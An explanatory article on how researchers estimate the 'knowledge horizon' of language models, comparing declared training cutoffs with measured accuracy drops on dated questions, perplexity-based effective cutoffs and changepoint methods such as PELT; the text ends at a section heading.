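# Knowledge horizons in language model evaluation

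## What a knowledge horizon is meant to capture

A knowledge horizon is researchers' estimate of the date up to which a language model knows newly public facts, based on its answers to questions about dated events. A language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from a very large amount of text and uses them to write. It stores what it learns in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which stop changing when training ends. A model with a horizon in February will usually fail to say who won an election that May, even if it can explain well how elections work.

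A language model is trained in two stages. In pretraining, it learns language and most of its facts by predicting text in an enormous collection of documents. In post-training, the developer trains it further, for instance on instructions and on people's preferences between answers, so that it behaves as a useful assistant. Anthropic (2026) describes both stages in its Transparency Hub, a public summary of each Claude model. The developer then tests and releases the model, often months after the newest document was added to the training data. *How stale is your AI?* (Jozefiak, 2026), a personal tracker of 20 current models, lists gaps between cutoff and release ranging from about two months for Claude Opus 5 to thirteen for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

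Researchers measure the horizon closed-book, meaning the model answers without web search, documents or other tools. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a test that uses financial facts, gives the model only a question, four possible answers and instructions on how to reply. The facts must also be new in the month under test. An interest-rate decision qualifies because nobody could read it before the central bank announced it. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025), a similar test that uses news stories, dropped a question about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021 because a model can answer it without any news from 2021.

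### Five dates for one model

Five dates are relevant to how current a model is, and people often quote one as if it were another. Claude Sonnet 4 is a useful example because public sources give all five. The developer, Anthropic, gives two of them in *Choosing a model*, a documentation page for customers, and the other three come from a comparison table by Pęzik and colleagues.

| Date | What it marks | Claude Sonnet 4 | Source |
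|---|---|---|---|
| Last training text | The newest material in the training data | March 2025, by the developer's account | Anthropic |
| Declared cutoff | The date the developer publishes for the model's knowledge | January 2025 | Anthropic |
| Self-stated date | The model's reply when someone asks for its cutoff | April 2024 | Pęzik and colleagues |
| Measured horizon | The point at which accuracy on new facts drops | February 2023 and December 2024 | Pęzik and colleagues |
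| Release date | The day the developer makes the model available | 22 May 2025 | Pęzik and colleagues |

The earliest and latest entries are 27 months apart. The measured horizon has two values because accuracy fell twice, modestly in early 2023 and steeply at the end of 2024.

Outsiders can rarely check the date of the last training text, so they depend on what the developer discloses, which may be incomplete. For GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, Li and colleagues report an official knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026 and a separate statement that OpenAI collected some of the training data no later than 6 August. The training data could therefore include material more than three months newer than the official cutoff.

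The self-stated date is the easiest to obtain but a poor guide. Claude Sonnet 4's self-stated date was nine months earlier than its declared cutoff. More generally, a model's claims about its knowledge may not match its actual answers, so *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) scores the two separately.

The release date, by contrast, is a strict upper bound on what a model can have learned, with one exception, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025). Developers often begin every conversation with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that can include recent news. The Claude.ai system prompt reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration when the underlying model had a cutoff of November 2024. A model can repeat such a fact without having learned it, so a system prompt like this would spoil a closed-book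 test. Pęzik and colleagues also trust the release date less for models that the public can reach only through a company's servers. Li and colleagues record the days on which they queried the GPT models, because a company may later update a model without changing its name.

### What developers mean by a cutoff

Developers use the word "cutoff" in different senses, and some use it in two, so a declared cutoff is not enough to determine a model's knowledge horizon.

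Anthropic has published two dates for most of its models. The reliable knowledge cutoff is the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". The training data cutoff is the latest date that the training data covers. Claude Haiku 4.5 has a reliable knowledge cutoff of February 2025 and a training data cutoff of July 2025. When Anthropic released the model on 15 October 2025, its reliable knowledge cutoff was more than seven months old and its training data cutoff was about three months old.

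The gap between these two dates varies by model, so adding a fixed number of months to one does not reliably give the other. On the same documentation page, the gap is one month for Claude Sonnet 3.7, two months for Claude Sonnet 4 and six months for Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Li and colleagues, both dates are June 2026 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

The choice between them matters when a table gives only one date. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists a "knowledge cutoff" for each model, and for Haiku 4.5 it gives the training-data date, July 2025. Jozefiak also lists July 2025, while Li and colleagues list February 2025 as the official cutoff. All three entries are accurate, but a reader who saw only one of them could be wrong by five months about what the model reliably knows.

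Google qualifies its cutoff differently, by domain. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), a model card (a developer's fact sheet), gives a knowledge cutoff of March 2026 but notes that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025. The two dates are fourteen months apart, and the card does not specify which domains each applies to. An earlier card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, gives only the March 2026 date. Google DeepMind describes the January 2025 limit as common to the Gemini 3 family, so it probably applied to the earlier model as well.

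Other developers publish less. Li and colleagues found no cutoff of any kind in the official sources they checked for four of Alibaba's Qwen models. For DeepSeek's V4.1, they found only a May 2025 date for some materials and a rough period, 2024 to 2026, when the company gathered web pages. In September 2026, Jozefiak counted published cutoffs for 10 of 20 current models. The count is rough because it leaves out Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose model card gives a date.

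Paleka and colleagues suggest that declared cutoffs are loose because developers publish them to warn users when answers may become unreliable, not to give researchers an exact boundary between what a model has seen and what it hasn't. The date may also cover only pretraining, in which case preference data collected later can add a small amount of newer information to the model. A declared cutoff is useful evidence about a model, but two declared cutoffs may not measure the same thing, which is the main argument for asking every model the same dated questions.

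### The question the figure answers

A knowledge horizon measures the recency of the facts a model can recall unaided. It summarizes recall across many facts because models do not seem to hold a single internal date that a researcher could read off. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) reports a test that asked models for the latest instance of 18 recurring events, such as the Summer Olympics. No model's answers consistently pointed to one year.

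"Knowledge horizon" has no agreed definition. Pęzik and colleagues use the term "temporal training boundaries" and look for a changepoint, a date at which the average score shifts to a new level. Li and colleagues fit a line to monthly accuracy and report two dates. The Transition Start is the last month before accuracy begins to fall, and the FinCut Boundary is the first month at which it has reached its lower level. Another term, "effective cutoff", means the date that best matches a model's knowledge of one source or topic, regardless of the cutoff the developer declares.

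Grounding Page's *The knowledge gap of AI models* (2026) defines a "knowledge horizon" as the most recent event about which a model answered correctly. Grounding Page is a commercial site, cited here only for its wording. The choice of definition can change the date of a horizon by months. Suppose a model answers 60% of new questions correctly up to January, declines steadily until it reaches the level of guessing in June, and then answers one question about August correctly. Its horizon is January by the start of the decline, June by the end of it, and August by the last correct answer. The August date depends on one answer, which may have been a lucky guess. A stated horizon is therefore incomplete without a note on whether it marks the start or the end of the decline.

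A knowledge horizon is a calendar date, unlike the "time horizon" that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes for new models. METR's figure is the time, in minutes or hours, that a skilled person would need for tasks the model can complete about half the time. The two measures are unrelated, so a model could have a long time horizon and know nothing about the past year.

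A model can have a recent knowledge horizon without knowing a lot. Pęzik and colleagues asked models about the news and scored each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with a reference answer. The scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b, dropped within eight weeks of each other in autumn 2023, so their horizons are nearly the same. Before the drop, however, GPT-4o averaged 1.46 and gpt-oss-120b only 0.72.

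A knowledge horizon does not measure reasoning either. Li and colleagues asked models to recall companies' quarterly earnings, and separately to forecast the same earnings from supplied documents. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol recalled 87% of the results disclosed before its recall began to decline and 31% of those disclosed after the decline had ended. Its forecasts also got worse for the later quarters, but so did those of an older control model, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. A test of this size could miss a small effect, but the researchers detected no loss in the ability to work with supplied material that matched the large loss of recall.

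Finally, the figure does not account for search. A model with a web browser can answer questions about yesterday, whatever its horizon. As Jozefiak points out, what it finds serves only the current conversation. The model's own knowledge does not change. That knowledge still matters when a model can search because, as Pęzik and colleagues warn, the model may not recognise that a question depends on recent events, or may retrieve only part of what it needs.

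### Why a safety result needs a date

Developers usually publish two other kinds of figure with a new model. The first is scores from a capability suite, which is a set of tests of what the model can do. Google DeepMind's suite for Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, includes coding, office work, long documents, computer use and scientific reasoning. The second is a single number that combines the results of many such tests, which some developers calculate, as Anthropic does with its capability index.

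A safety pass rate is the share of safety test items on which graders find the model's behaviour acceptable. Anthropic tested Claude Haiku 5.5 on 300 harmful requests about elections, including requests to spread false information about how to vote, and the model responded safely to all of them, a pass rate of 100%. Anthropic also asked it 300 legitimate election questions, and it refused one (0.33%). The second set matters because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the first.

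Neither kind of figure shows how recent the model's facts are, and some safety judgements depend on this. Suppose someone requests a leaflet telling voters that they may register on polling day. Whether the leaflet informs or misleads people depends on the current rule, and if the rule changed after the model's horizon, the model will judge the request by the old one. Many harmful requests don't depend on recent facts. A message that threatens people who turn up to vote is harmful in any year, and the horizon adds little to the evaluation of such items. The overall pass rate alone doesn't show how many items are of each sort, or whether the model passed because it behaved well, lacked a skill or lacked a fact.

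While testing Meta's Llama 3.1 70B-Instruct, Pęzik and colleagues asked it indirectly whether manufacturing workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed any intervention. The answer relied on older, less protective American thresholds. It did not mention that this level had become the European Union's biological limit under rules of February 2024, or indicate that its information might be out of date. This was a single exchange, and an EU limit does not bind an American employer. But the researchers place the model's likely cutoff in October 2023, four months before the new rules, so anyone who knew that date would have had a reason to check the current limits before relying on the answer.

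## Why knowledge thins out before the training data ends

A language model's accuracy on new facts usually declines over several months rather than dropping all at once. The decline can start well before the training data ends, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4.

### Height and position

A coverage curve shows this decline. It plots a model's accuracy on new facts by the month in which each fact became public. For a month t, the height of the curve is

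K(t) = correct answers about facts from month t ÷ questions asked about facts from month t

Nobody can ask about every fact, so a measured value of K(t) depends on which facts the testers chose. Li and colleagues, who call their version a "monthly knowledge profile", ask 200 questions for each month. They keep the mix of subjects and sources constant because a month with easier questions could otherwise look like a month the model knows better. Their questions have four options, so guessing gives a score of about 25%.

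The height of the curve before it falls shows breadth, meaning how much the model knows about a typical month. The point where it falls shows recency, which is easy to confuse with breadth. The two invented models below answer four-option questions like those of Li and colleagues. Model A has broader knowledge than Model B, but its knowledge falls off at an earlier date.

| Month the facts became public | Model A | Model B |
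|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 85% | 55% |
| September 2024 | 55% | 55% |
| March 2025 | 25% | 55% |
| September 2025 | 25% | 40% |
| March 2026 | 25% | 25% |

Model A would score 43% and Model B 46% on a test that drew equally on these five months. The scores are close, but Model A is far better on facts from March 2024 and does no better than guessing on facts from March 2025.

Something similar happens with real models. *TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on notable events from around the world. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 beat the older GPT-4o by 14 percentage points across all the events, but by only 2 points on events before 2023. Most of the lead came from GPT-4.1's accuracy falling later, because its cutoff was July 2024 rather than October 2023.

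### Recent events have less text

The simplest explanation for the slope is that people keep writing about an event after it happens. Suppose a developer collects text until the end of December. By then, people will have been writing about a January election for eleven months, but about a late November election for only about a month. This writing includes reports of results and court challenges, encyclopaedia entries, and passing mentions in articles about other things.

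If a(s) is the amount of text that people publish about an event s months after it happens, the training data can contain at most

a(0) + a(1) + … + a(T − t)

where t is the month of the event and T is the last month of collection. The sum has fewer terms as t approaches T. Since models tend to recall a fact better when more of their training text repeats it, K(t) should decline before T and not drop suddenly at T.

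This explanation is plausible but inferred. To test it directly, researchers would have to measure how much text in a training set covers each event and compare those amounts with the model's answers, month by month.

*ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) offers some indirect support. It tested 67 models on Vietnam's reform of 1 July 2025, which cut the country's 63 provinces to 34, abolished its districts, and merged, renamed or divided almost all of its wards (the smaller units within the districts). At least 20 of the models had learned about the reform, but when asked plain questions about old addresses, 14 of those 20 each named the new province alone in at most 11% of answers. Adding a post-reform date to the question raised that share to as much as 100%. These models had learned the new map but usually answered from the old one, probably because decades of text describe it, although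 the study did not measure how much text of each kind the models had seen.

The result also affects coverage curves, because a question about a changed fact can make a model look ignorant of something it has learned, unless the question gives a date. A change can also appear in training data before its details do. Vietnam's parliament adopted the new provinces on 12 June. Phan and Nguyen point out that a model whose training data ended later that month might know that the number of provinces had changed but not where a particular ward now belonged.

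### Old copies in new data

The age of a training set also depends on how many old documents it contains. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date of the version of a source that a model matches most closely. A developer may truthfully report training a model on a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but the model may match a 2019 version better.

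To find the effective cutoff, Cheng and colleagues took about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited articles and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured each model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity is a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Models read text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and give each possible next token a probability. For a text of N tokens,

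perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i | all the tokens before it))

where the sum runs over all N tokens. If a model gives every token that actually comes next a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. At one in two, it is 2. A model usually has low perplexity on text that closely resembles its training data.

The researchers measured perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each article, dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of the results for each month and averaged the rest. They rescaled each model's averages to run from 0 to 1, because raw perplexities aren't comparable between unrelated models. The month with the lowest value is the effective cutoff. The low point is sometimes broad, so the researchers recommend treating the cutoff as a range of dates rather than an exact month.

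The tests covered models whose training data was public or at least described. Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J all learned from the Pile, a public collection of text with a Wikipedia copy from March 2020, and all three matched March 2020 best. The method recovered the right date where the data was simple. Other models had effective cutoffs years earlier than their latest data. RedPajama's data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but its effective cutoff was in mid-2019. FalconRW, which learned from web pages collected up to February 2023, matched January 2020 best.

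The researchers repeated the test on news, using 500 *New York Times* articles for each month from January 2016 to July 2020 and only models whose web data ended by 2020. They found no large gap, since perplexity rose in early 2020, about when that data ended. This is probably because a news article usually has one version, while a Wikipedia article has many, and a training set can contain more old versions than new ones.

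This difference limits what we can infer about a coverage curve from an effective cutoff. A model that matches 2019 Wikipedia may still contain plenty of information about events in 2022. Old copies reduce accuracy most on facts that change, such as who runs a company, because the training data then contains several competing answers.

To find out why the dates differed, Cheng and colleagues searched nearly 4 trillion tokens of open training data for passages resembling the Wikipedia articles. They matched each passage to the monthly version it most resembled and found two causes.

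The first reason is that new web crawls contain old pages. Most large training sets rely on Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly copies a large part of the web. A 2023 crawl picks up many pages that reproduce years-old versions of Wikipedia. In RedPajama's training data, over 80% of the Wikipedia documents matched versions from before 2023. The model's perplexity was lowest on versions from mid-2019, around the date of most of the versions in the data.

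The second is that filters miss duplicates. Developers try to remove repeated text, but their software can miss copies with small differences. In C4, a widely used web collection, the researchers found two documents that differed only in their spacing. FalconRW's developers excluded Wikipedia's own website, but copies of its articles from other sites remained in the dataset.

A comparison between two versions of Pythia comes closest to an experiment. The Pile's creators deliberately included their March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. When developers trained Pythia on a version of the Pile without the repeats, the sharp low point at March 2020 disappeared and the effective cutoff for Wikipedia moved earlier, because the extra copies had been outweighing old pages from the web. The amount of text from a period, and not only the date of the newest text, therefore affects what a model matches,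 as the explanation about accumulating text assumes.

Both causes are well established for these open datasets, but for commercial models they are reasonable guesses. Ai2, the institute that develops the open OLMo models, published an account of the study, *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), in which Marone says the team also analysed some closed models but could not verify the findings in the same way.

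### What later work changed

The perplexity method needs the probability a model gives to each token, so it works only on open models, as Pęzik and colleagues note. This is one reason they ask models questions instead. They also found that a single model can have several partial cutoffs, which estimating one effective cutoff per source would miss.

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* repeated the Wikipedia test on five newer models and compared the results with the date each model's training data ends. The table below shows six of the thirteen models it compared.

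| Model | End of training data | Best-matching Wikipedia | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | September 2020 | March 2020 | 6 months |
| OLMo 7B | February or March 2023 | February or March 2020 | 36 months |
| RedPajama 7B | June 2023 | June 2019 | 48 months |
| Llama 3.2 1B | December 2023 | November 2020 | 37 months |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 55 months |
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | September 2018 | 63 months |

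The mismatch has not gone away. The average gap across all thirteen models was 2.71 years, and the five newer models had gaps of 37 to 63 months. However, the original collection of Wikipedia versions stops in April 2023, so it could not show a better match with a later month.

The same study found that verb tense gives a better estimate of when pretraining data ends. The researchers gave each model the start of a sentence, such as "In 2022 there", and checked whether it gave a higher probability to a past-tense verb or to a present or future one. The first year for which the past tense became less likely was, on average, 0.85 years from the end of the training data. Perplexity on Wikipedia is therefore a poor guide to the date of the last training text. The effective cutoff is still valid, since Cheng and colleagues defined it as the version of a source that a model matches. GPT-J's six-month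 gap, for example, matches its training data, which ended six months after the date of the Wikipedia copy it contained.

### Newer text late in training

Some developers end pretraining with a smaller, carefully selected set of documents. If those documents are newer than the rest, they can partly offset the weight of older text. OLMo 2's pretraining had two stages. After the second, the year implied by the model's verb tenses moved from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller version and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger one. In samples of the training text, the year implied by counts of the phrase "In [year] there" with each tense moved from 2020 to 2024. This is good evidence that the second stage changed the year the models treated as the present. It is only an inference that the stage also improved recall of recent facts.

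*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a controlled study of OLMo 2, suggests that text gains only a small advantage from appearing late in training. The researchers placed copies of documents at different points in a training run and tracked how much each copy improved the model's prediction of that document. Only 21% of the initial improvement from the earliest copies survived to the end of training, compared with 82% for the latest. But the late copies' initial improvement was only about a quarter as large, because parameter updates shrink as training goes on. As a result, early and late copies ended up with nearly equal effects.

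If this also holds for facts, a late training stage probably helps more because of what the developer puts in it than because it comes last. But the study measured how well the model predicted particular documents, not whether it could answer questions about them.

### Coverage by country and language

A single coverage curve averages over facts on which models' accuracy varies widely. Almeida and colleagues built their test from Wikipedia's yearly lists of notable events for 22 countries and a "World" category, covering January 2015 to April 2025. The language model DeepSeek-V3 wrote questions from the news reports and other sources that those lists cite. The test has 17,370 questions in English and 6,076 translations into local languages. DeepSeek-V3 also marked the answers, and its marks matched a human marker's on 88.5% of a sample of 200.

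Accuracy was fairly stable for events from 2015 to 2022 and fell noticeably for those from 2023 to 2025. Most models also refused more often to answer questions about the later period. That period is too wide to show how steeply accuracy declined, since it includes months before and after the models' cutoffs.

Accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower for 12 countries than for the United States, and the biggest gap, 41 points, was for places such as the Democratic Republic of Congo. Newer events explain little of this, because nine countries still had gaps of at least 20 points when only events before 2023 were counted, and the biggest was 40. The curves for these countries are lower throughout, including in years that every model's training data covered.

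Accuracy tended to be higher for richer countries. Its rank correlation with national income (GDP) was 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings, but its correlation with population was only 0.15. Almeida and colleagues suggest that models have seen more text about wealthy countries, which is likely, but they did not measure the text. The event lists also differ in length, with 4,242 questions for the United Kingdom and 288 for the Democratic Republic of Congo, only six of which concern 2018 to 2020. A longer list probably includes more minor events, so the gap for equally prominent events could be larger than the measured one.

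Language mattered less than country in most cases. For 10 of the 16 countries with translated questions, average accuracy changed by less than 3% when the researchers asked in the local language. Accuracy dropped sharply in Amharic (Ethiopia) and Tok Pisin (Papua New Guinea). Qwen2-72B lost accuracy largely because it refused more questions in languages other than English. The test counts refusals as wrong answers, so a model's score can fall even if it could have answered just as many questions correctly.

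Models can also lack older facts. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes events after a model's cutoff from a "Forgotten Past" of historical facts that people rarely discuss online. These historical gaps are worse for regions whose records reached the internet late or only in part. A low point on a coverage curve therefore does not always mean that the training data has run out.

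### Model size and obscure facts

Prominence matters within a country too, and larger models know more of the obscure facts. A model can often work out the answer to a reasoning problem, but it has to store facts such as the year a small museum opened, and a model with more parameters has room for more of them.

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026; not the Li who led the work on *FinCutBench*) measured how factual knowledge varies with model size. The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, on facts such as founding years, places and the research fields of computer scientists. Across 93 open-weight models, accuracy rose by about 15.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. Size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores.

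The gain depended on how obscure the facts were. A tenfold increase added about 7 points in the easiest tier, where small models already do well, and 30 points in the fourth. In the hardest tier it added only 2, because even very large models missed most of the questions.

Li's method of choosing questions somewhat exaggerates this pattern. Li assigned questions to tiers by checking which of six increasingly capable models could answer them, and dropped about 15% of the candidates because a stronger model failed where a weaker one succeeded. This favours questions that larger models are more likely to answer. The exact slope is therefore less certain than the general relationship, which earlier research also found within a single family of models.

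Release date made almost no difference to accuracy among 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a given size, accuracy rose by 0.13 points a month, which is too little to distinguish from zero. Li calculates that it would have risen by about 1.3 points a month if factual recall had improved as quickly as other skills have in models of the same size. A newer small model may reason much better than an older one and answer questions about later events, but it probably won't recall many more obscure facts.

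The scores also depend on how often a model refuses to answer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.5%, while the later Opus 4.8 scored 61.9%. Li attributes the drop mainly to more frequent refusals, not to lost knowledge.

A model's size could affect the slope of its coverage curve as well as the height. A new fact resembles an obscure one because little text about it exists yet. A larger model might therefore stay accurate closer to the end of the training data than a smaller model that learned from the same text. Existing evidence doesn't settle this. Cheng and colleagues found that Pythia models with 460 million to 12 billion parameters all matched the same month of Wikipedia, but matching a version of an article is easier than recalling a fact that appeared only a few times.

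## Finding the date at which answers fail

Unlike the perplexity test, dated questions work on closed models as well as open ones. LLMLagBench, which Pęzik and colleagues published in November 2025, contains 1,713 questions about the news, roughly seven for each week since January 2021. The model writes its own answers instead of choosing from a list, so a lucky guess is much less likely than on a four-option test.

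### Choosing the questions

The researchers grouped about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 by day and topic. On average, ten outlets had reported each story they selected, so the questions favour prominent news. DeepSeek-V3 drafted 8,415 questions and answers from the articles. The researchers checked the drafts by hand and kept about one in five.

All 11 outlets that supplied the questions are British or American. The *Independent* accounts for 35% of the final set and the *Daily Mail* for another 16%. A date from LLMLagBench therefore reflects a model's knowledge of widely reported news in English. The researchers plan separate versions for regional news, beginning with Poland's.

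Each question must be unpredictable, meaning that nobody could have answered it reliably before the news came out. Despite detailed instructions, DeepSeek-V3 occasionally drafted questions that were trivial to answer, and the researchers rejected these. Their published examples include the following:

| What the question asks | Date in the list | Decision | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eileen Gu's Big Air score at the Beijing Olympics | 5 February 2022 | Accepted | Nobody knew the score before the event |
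| The day Disney announced Bob Iger's return | 19 November 2022 | Accepted | Disney had not scheduled it publicly |
| What Arthur Conan Doyle was doing, according to the 1921 census | 1 January 2022 | Accepted | The census records had only just become public |
| The date of Queen Elizabeth II's funeral | 17 September 2022 | Rejected | The date was public in advance |
| The winner of the 2021 Grand National | 9 April 2022 | Rejected | The race was a year old |

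The dates appear to mark the start of seven-day periods, which would explain why an event on 8 February has the date 5 February. The census question is about something that happened a century earlier, but it is still a fair test of knowledge from 2022 because the fact became public that year.

One accepted example asks what John Legend performed with two Ukrainian artists at the 2022 Grammy Awards, but the paper's main text dates it to 3 April 2024. With that date, a model whose knowledge stopped in 2023 could appear to have knowledge from 2024. The year is almost certainly a misprint, because the paper's longer list of examples gives 2 April 2022. The error did not affect the final benchmark, which excludes all the questions on that list.

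A correctly dated question can still be easy to guess. Pęzik and colleagues give the example of a 2025 US Open semi-final between Aryna Sabalenka and Jessica Pegula. A model that knew nothing about the match would have a 50% chance of naming the winner.

### Marking the answers

Every model receives the same instructions to answer concisely, avoid speculation, and write "I don't know" if it doesn't know the answer. Pęzik and colleagues count these abstentions and other evasive replies as refusals, a term that here does not mean declining a harmful request. They report the share of refusals separately because abstentions and wrong answers both lower the average score.

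DeepSeek-V3 also marks the answers. It gives 2 if an answer contains all the core ideas of the reference answer, 1 if it contains some of them and 0 if it contains none. To check the marking, two people scored answers to 500 of the questions. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two markers will sometimes agree by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

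If two markers would agree on 50% of answers by chance but actually agree on 90%, kappa is 0.8. DeepSeek-V3's kappa was high, at 0.81 with one person and 0.83 with the other. The researchers adjusted the judge's settings to maximise these values, so agreement on new answers might be slightly lower.

The judge can still make mistakes. A model with old data might reply that the boxer George Foreman is still alive when asked when he died. The judge might score this answer highly because it sounds reasonable, although Foreman died in March 2025.

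The researchers checked how much such errors matter using a version of Mistral Small 3.2 that had received further training. Of its answers to 252 questions from after its cutoff, 7.9% scored 2, 10.7% scored 1 and 81.4% scored 0. The original Mistral Small attempted only 15 questions about 2025 and got all of them wrong. Guesses and marking errors therefore slightly raise scores after a cutoff, but not enough to hide a large drop.

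### Locating the drop

Even a well-informed model misses some questions, so a single wrong answer is weak evidence about its horizon. Pęzik and colleagues use an algorithm called PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time) to find dates at which the average score shifts. Rebecca Killick, Paul Fearnhead and Idris Eckley published the algorithm in 2012.

PELT divides the scores, in date order, into segments. In the usual version for detecting changes in an average, it looks for the division with the lowest total cost:

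total cost = Σ (score − average of its segment)² + β × number of splits

The sum runs over all the scores. Adding a split never increases the squared error, so without the penalty β the algorithm could put every score in its own segment. Because of the penalty, a split must reduce the error by more than β to be worth keeping.

Suppose a model's monthly average scores are 1.6, 1.6, 1.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, with an overall average of 0.95. The table shows the cost of three ways of dividing the scores, with a low and a high penalty.

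| Where the splits are | Squared error | Total cost if β = 0.5 | Total cost if β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 2.295 | 2.295 | 2.295 |
| After the third month | 0.013 | 0.513 | 3.013 |
| After the second and third months | 0.007 | 1.007 | 6.007 |

Splitting after the third month, where the drop is obvious, reduces the squared error by about 2.28, so PELT keeps the split only if the penalty is below that figure. The best choice is therefore one split with a penalty of 0.5 and no split with a penalty of 3.

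Six scores can be divided in 32 ways, and each additional score doubles the number, so checking every division of 1,713 scores would be impossible. PELT instead works forward through the scores, using the best divisions up to earlier points to find the best division up to each new one. To save time without changing the answer, it permanently drops any earlier point that can no longer be the last split in the best division.

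The penalty affects how many drops the benchmark reports, and Pęzik and colleagues do not publish the value they used. They describe the drops as statistically significant, but PELT does not itself run a significance test. For Claude Sonnet 4, PELT reported two drops, in February 2023 and December 2024. If PELT uses squared error and there is one question per day, a single split in December 2024 reduces the error by about 250, and adding the February 2023 split reduces it by about 37 more. With any penalty between those figures, PELT would have reported one drop instead of two.

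### Results for five models

The table below covers the main cases in the paper. Where it gives several scores or abstention rates, they are for successive periods, and the measured drops mark where one period ends and the next begins.

| Model | Declared cutoff | Self-stated date | Measured drops | Average score | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | October or November 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 | 1.67 before the drops | 6.5% before, 77.0% after |
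| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 | 1.25, 0.93, 0.05 | 28.7%, 46.8%, 95.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | June 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 0.72, 0.19 | 5.9%, 32.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 | 1.11, 0.88, 0.13 | 46.1% after the last drop |
| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | November 2023 | January 2024 | 0.36, 0.14 | 0.4%, 12.6% |

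xAI's Grok-4 is the clearest case. PELT found two drops only six weeks apart, which the researchers reasonably treat as one boundary. It matches the cutoff xAI declares. The cutoff date in Grok-4's own output was about a year too early.

Claude Sonnet 4's December 2024 drop is also close to its declared cutoff. Its abstention rate after that date is 95.1%, so it rarely invents an answer about later events. But its score had already fallen by a quarter in early 2023, almost two years before the cutoff.

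Pęzik and colleagues give July 2024 as the declared cutoff for gpt-oss-120b, but OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives June 2024, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b*, a page for developers, gives 1 June. The measured drop is therefore about nine months before the declared cutoff, not ten, which is still a large gap. The training data may be one reason, since the model card says it focused on science, technology, engineering, mathematics, coding and general knowledge. If it contained relatively little news, the model would do poorly on news questions even for periods its data covers, as its average of 0.72 suggests. A test of programming knowledge might give a later date.

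Google's Gemma 3 models share a declared cutoff, but their last measured drops are four months apart. The smaller model's date is hard to trust because its score was already low before the drop. On the leaderboard, it averages 0.31 for December 2023, just before the drop, and 0.33 for December 2024, almost a year after it. It also attempts most of the questions it can't answer, abstaining on only 12.6% after the drop.

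A still weaker model may have no measurable horizon. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni-7B averaged 0.04 out of 2 and abstained on 87% of questions, and PELT found no drop. Its scores were too low throughout to show a decline (a floor effect), so the absence of a drop does not mean that the model's knowledge is current.

The cutoff dates that models state for themselves are unreliable across the benchmark. PELT found at least one drop for 34 of the 35 models in the paper, and at least 20 of those gave a date earlier than their last drop. Mistral Medium 3 and 3.1 both have drops in February 2023 and July 2024, but the older model gave December 2023 as its cutoff and the newer one gave November 2024. The newer model's later date is therefore not evidence that it knows more recent news.

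### Newer models

Pęzik and colleagues also maintain a live leaderboard with each model's average score for every month. It includes several models from after the main study.

| Model | Release date | Declared cutoff on the leaderboard | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 30 September 2024 | June and October 2024 |
| Gemini 3 Pro preview | November 2025 | January 2025 | December 2024 |
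| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | August 2025 | August 2022 and January 2025 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | December 2025 | None | February 2023 and September 2024 |

Gemini 3 Pro has the sharpest boundary. Its score fell from 1.57 for November 2024 to 0.63 for December, 0.14 for January and 0 for February. GPT-5's score fell more gradually, from 1.46 for June 2024 to 0.91 for July, 0.51 for September and 0.03 for December. PELT detects sudden shifts, so it represented this gradual decline as two separate drops, in June and October, on either side of the declared cutoff.

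Claude Opus 4.5's last measured drop comes seven months before its declared cutoff of August 2025. The leaderboard doesn't specify which of Anthropic's two kinds of cutoff it uses. If August 2025 is the end of the training data, the model's reliable knowledge would probably end earlier, which would explain some of the gap. Another part of the gap arises because the measured drop marks the start of the decline. Opus 4.5 still scored 0.62 for February 2025 and did not reach 0 until June.

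The questions stop on 22 October 2025, which limits the leaderboard's use for current models. GPT-6 Astra has an official cutoff of April 2026. If its knowledge extends that far, it should answer well up to the last question, and the benchmark could show only that the model's horizon is later than October 2025.

### Why some models have an early drop

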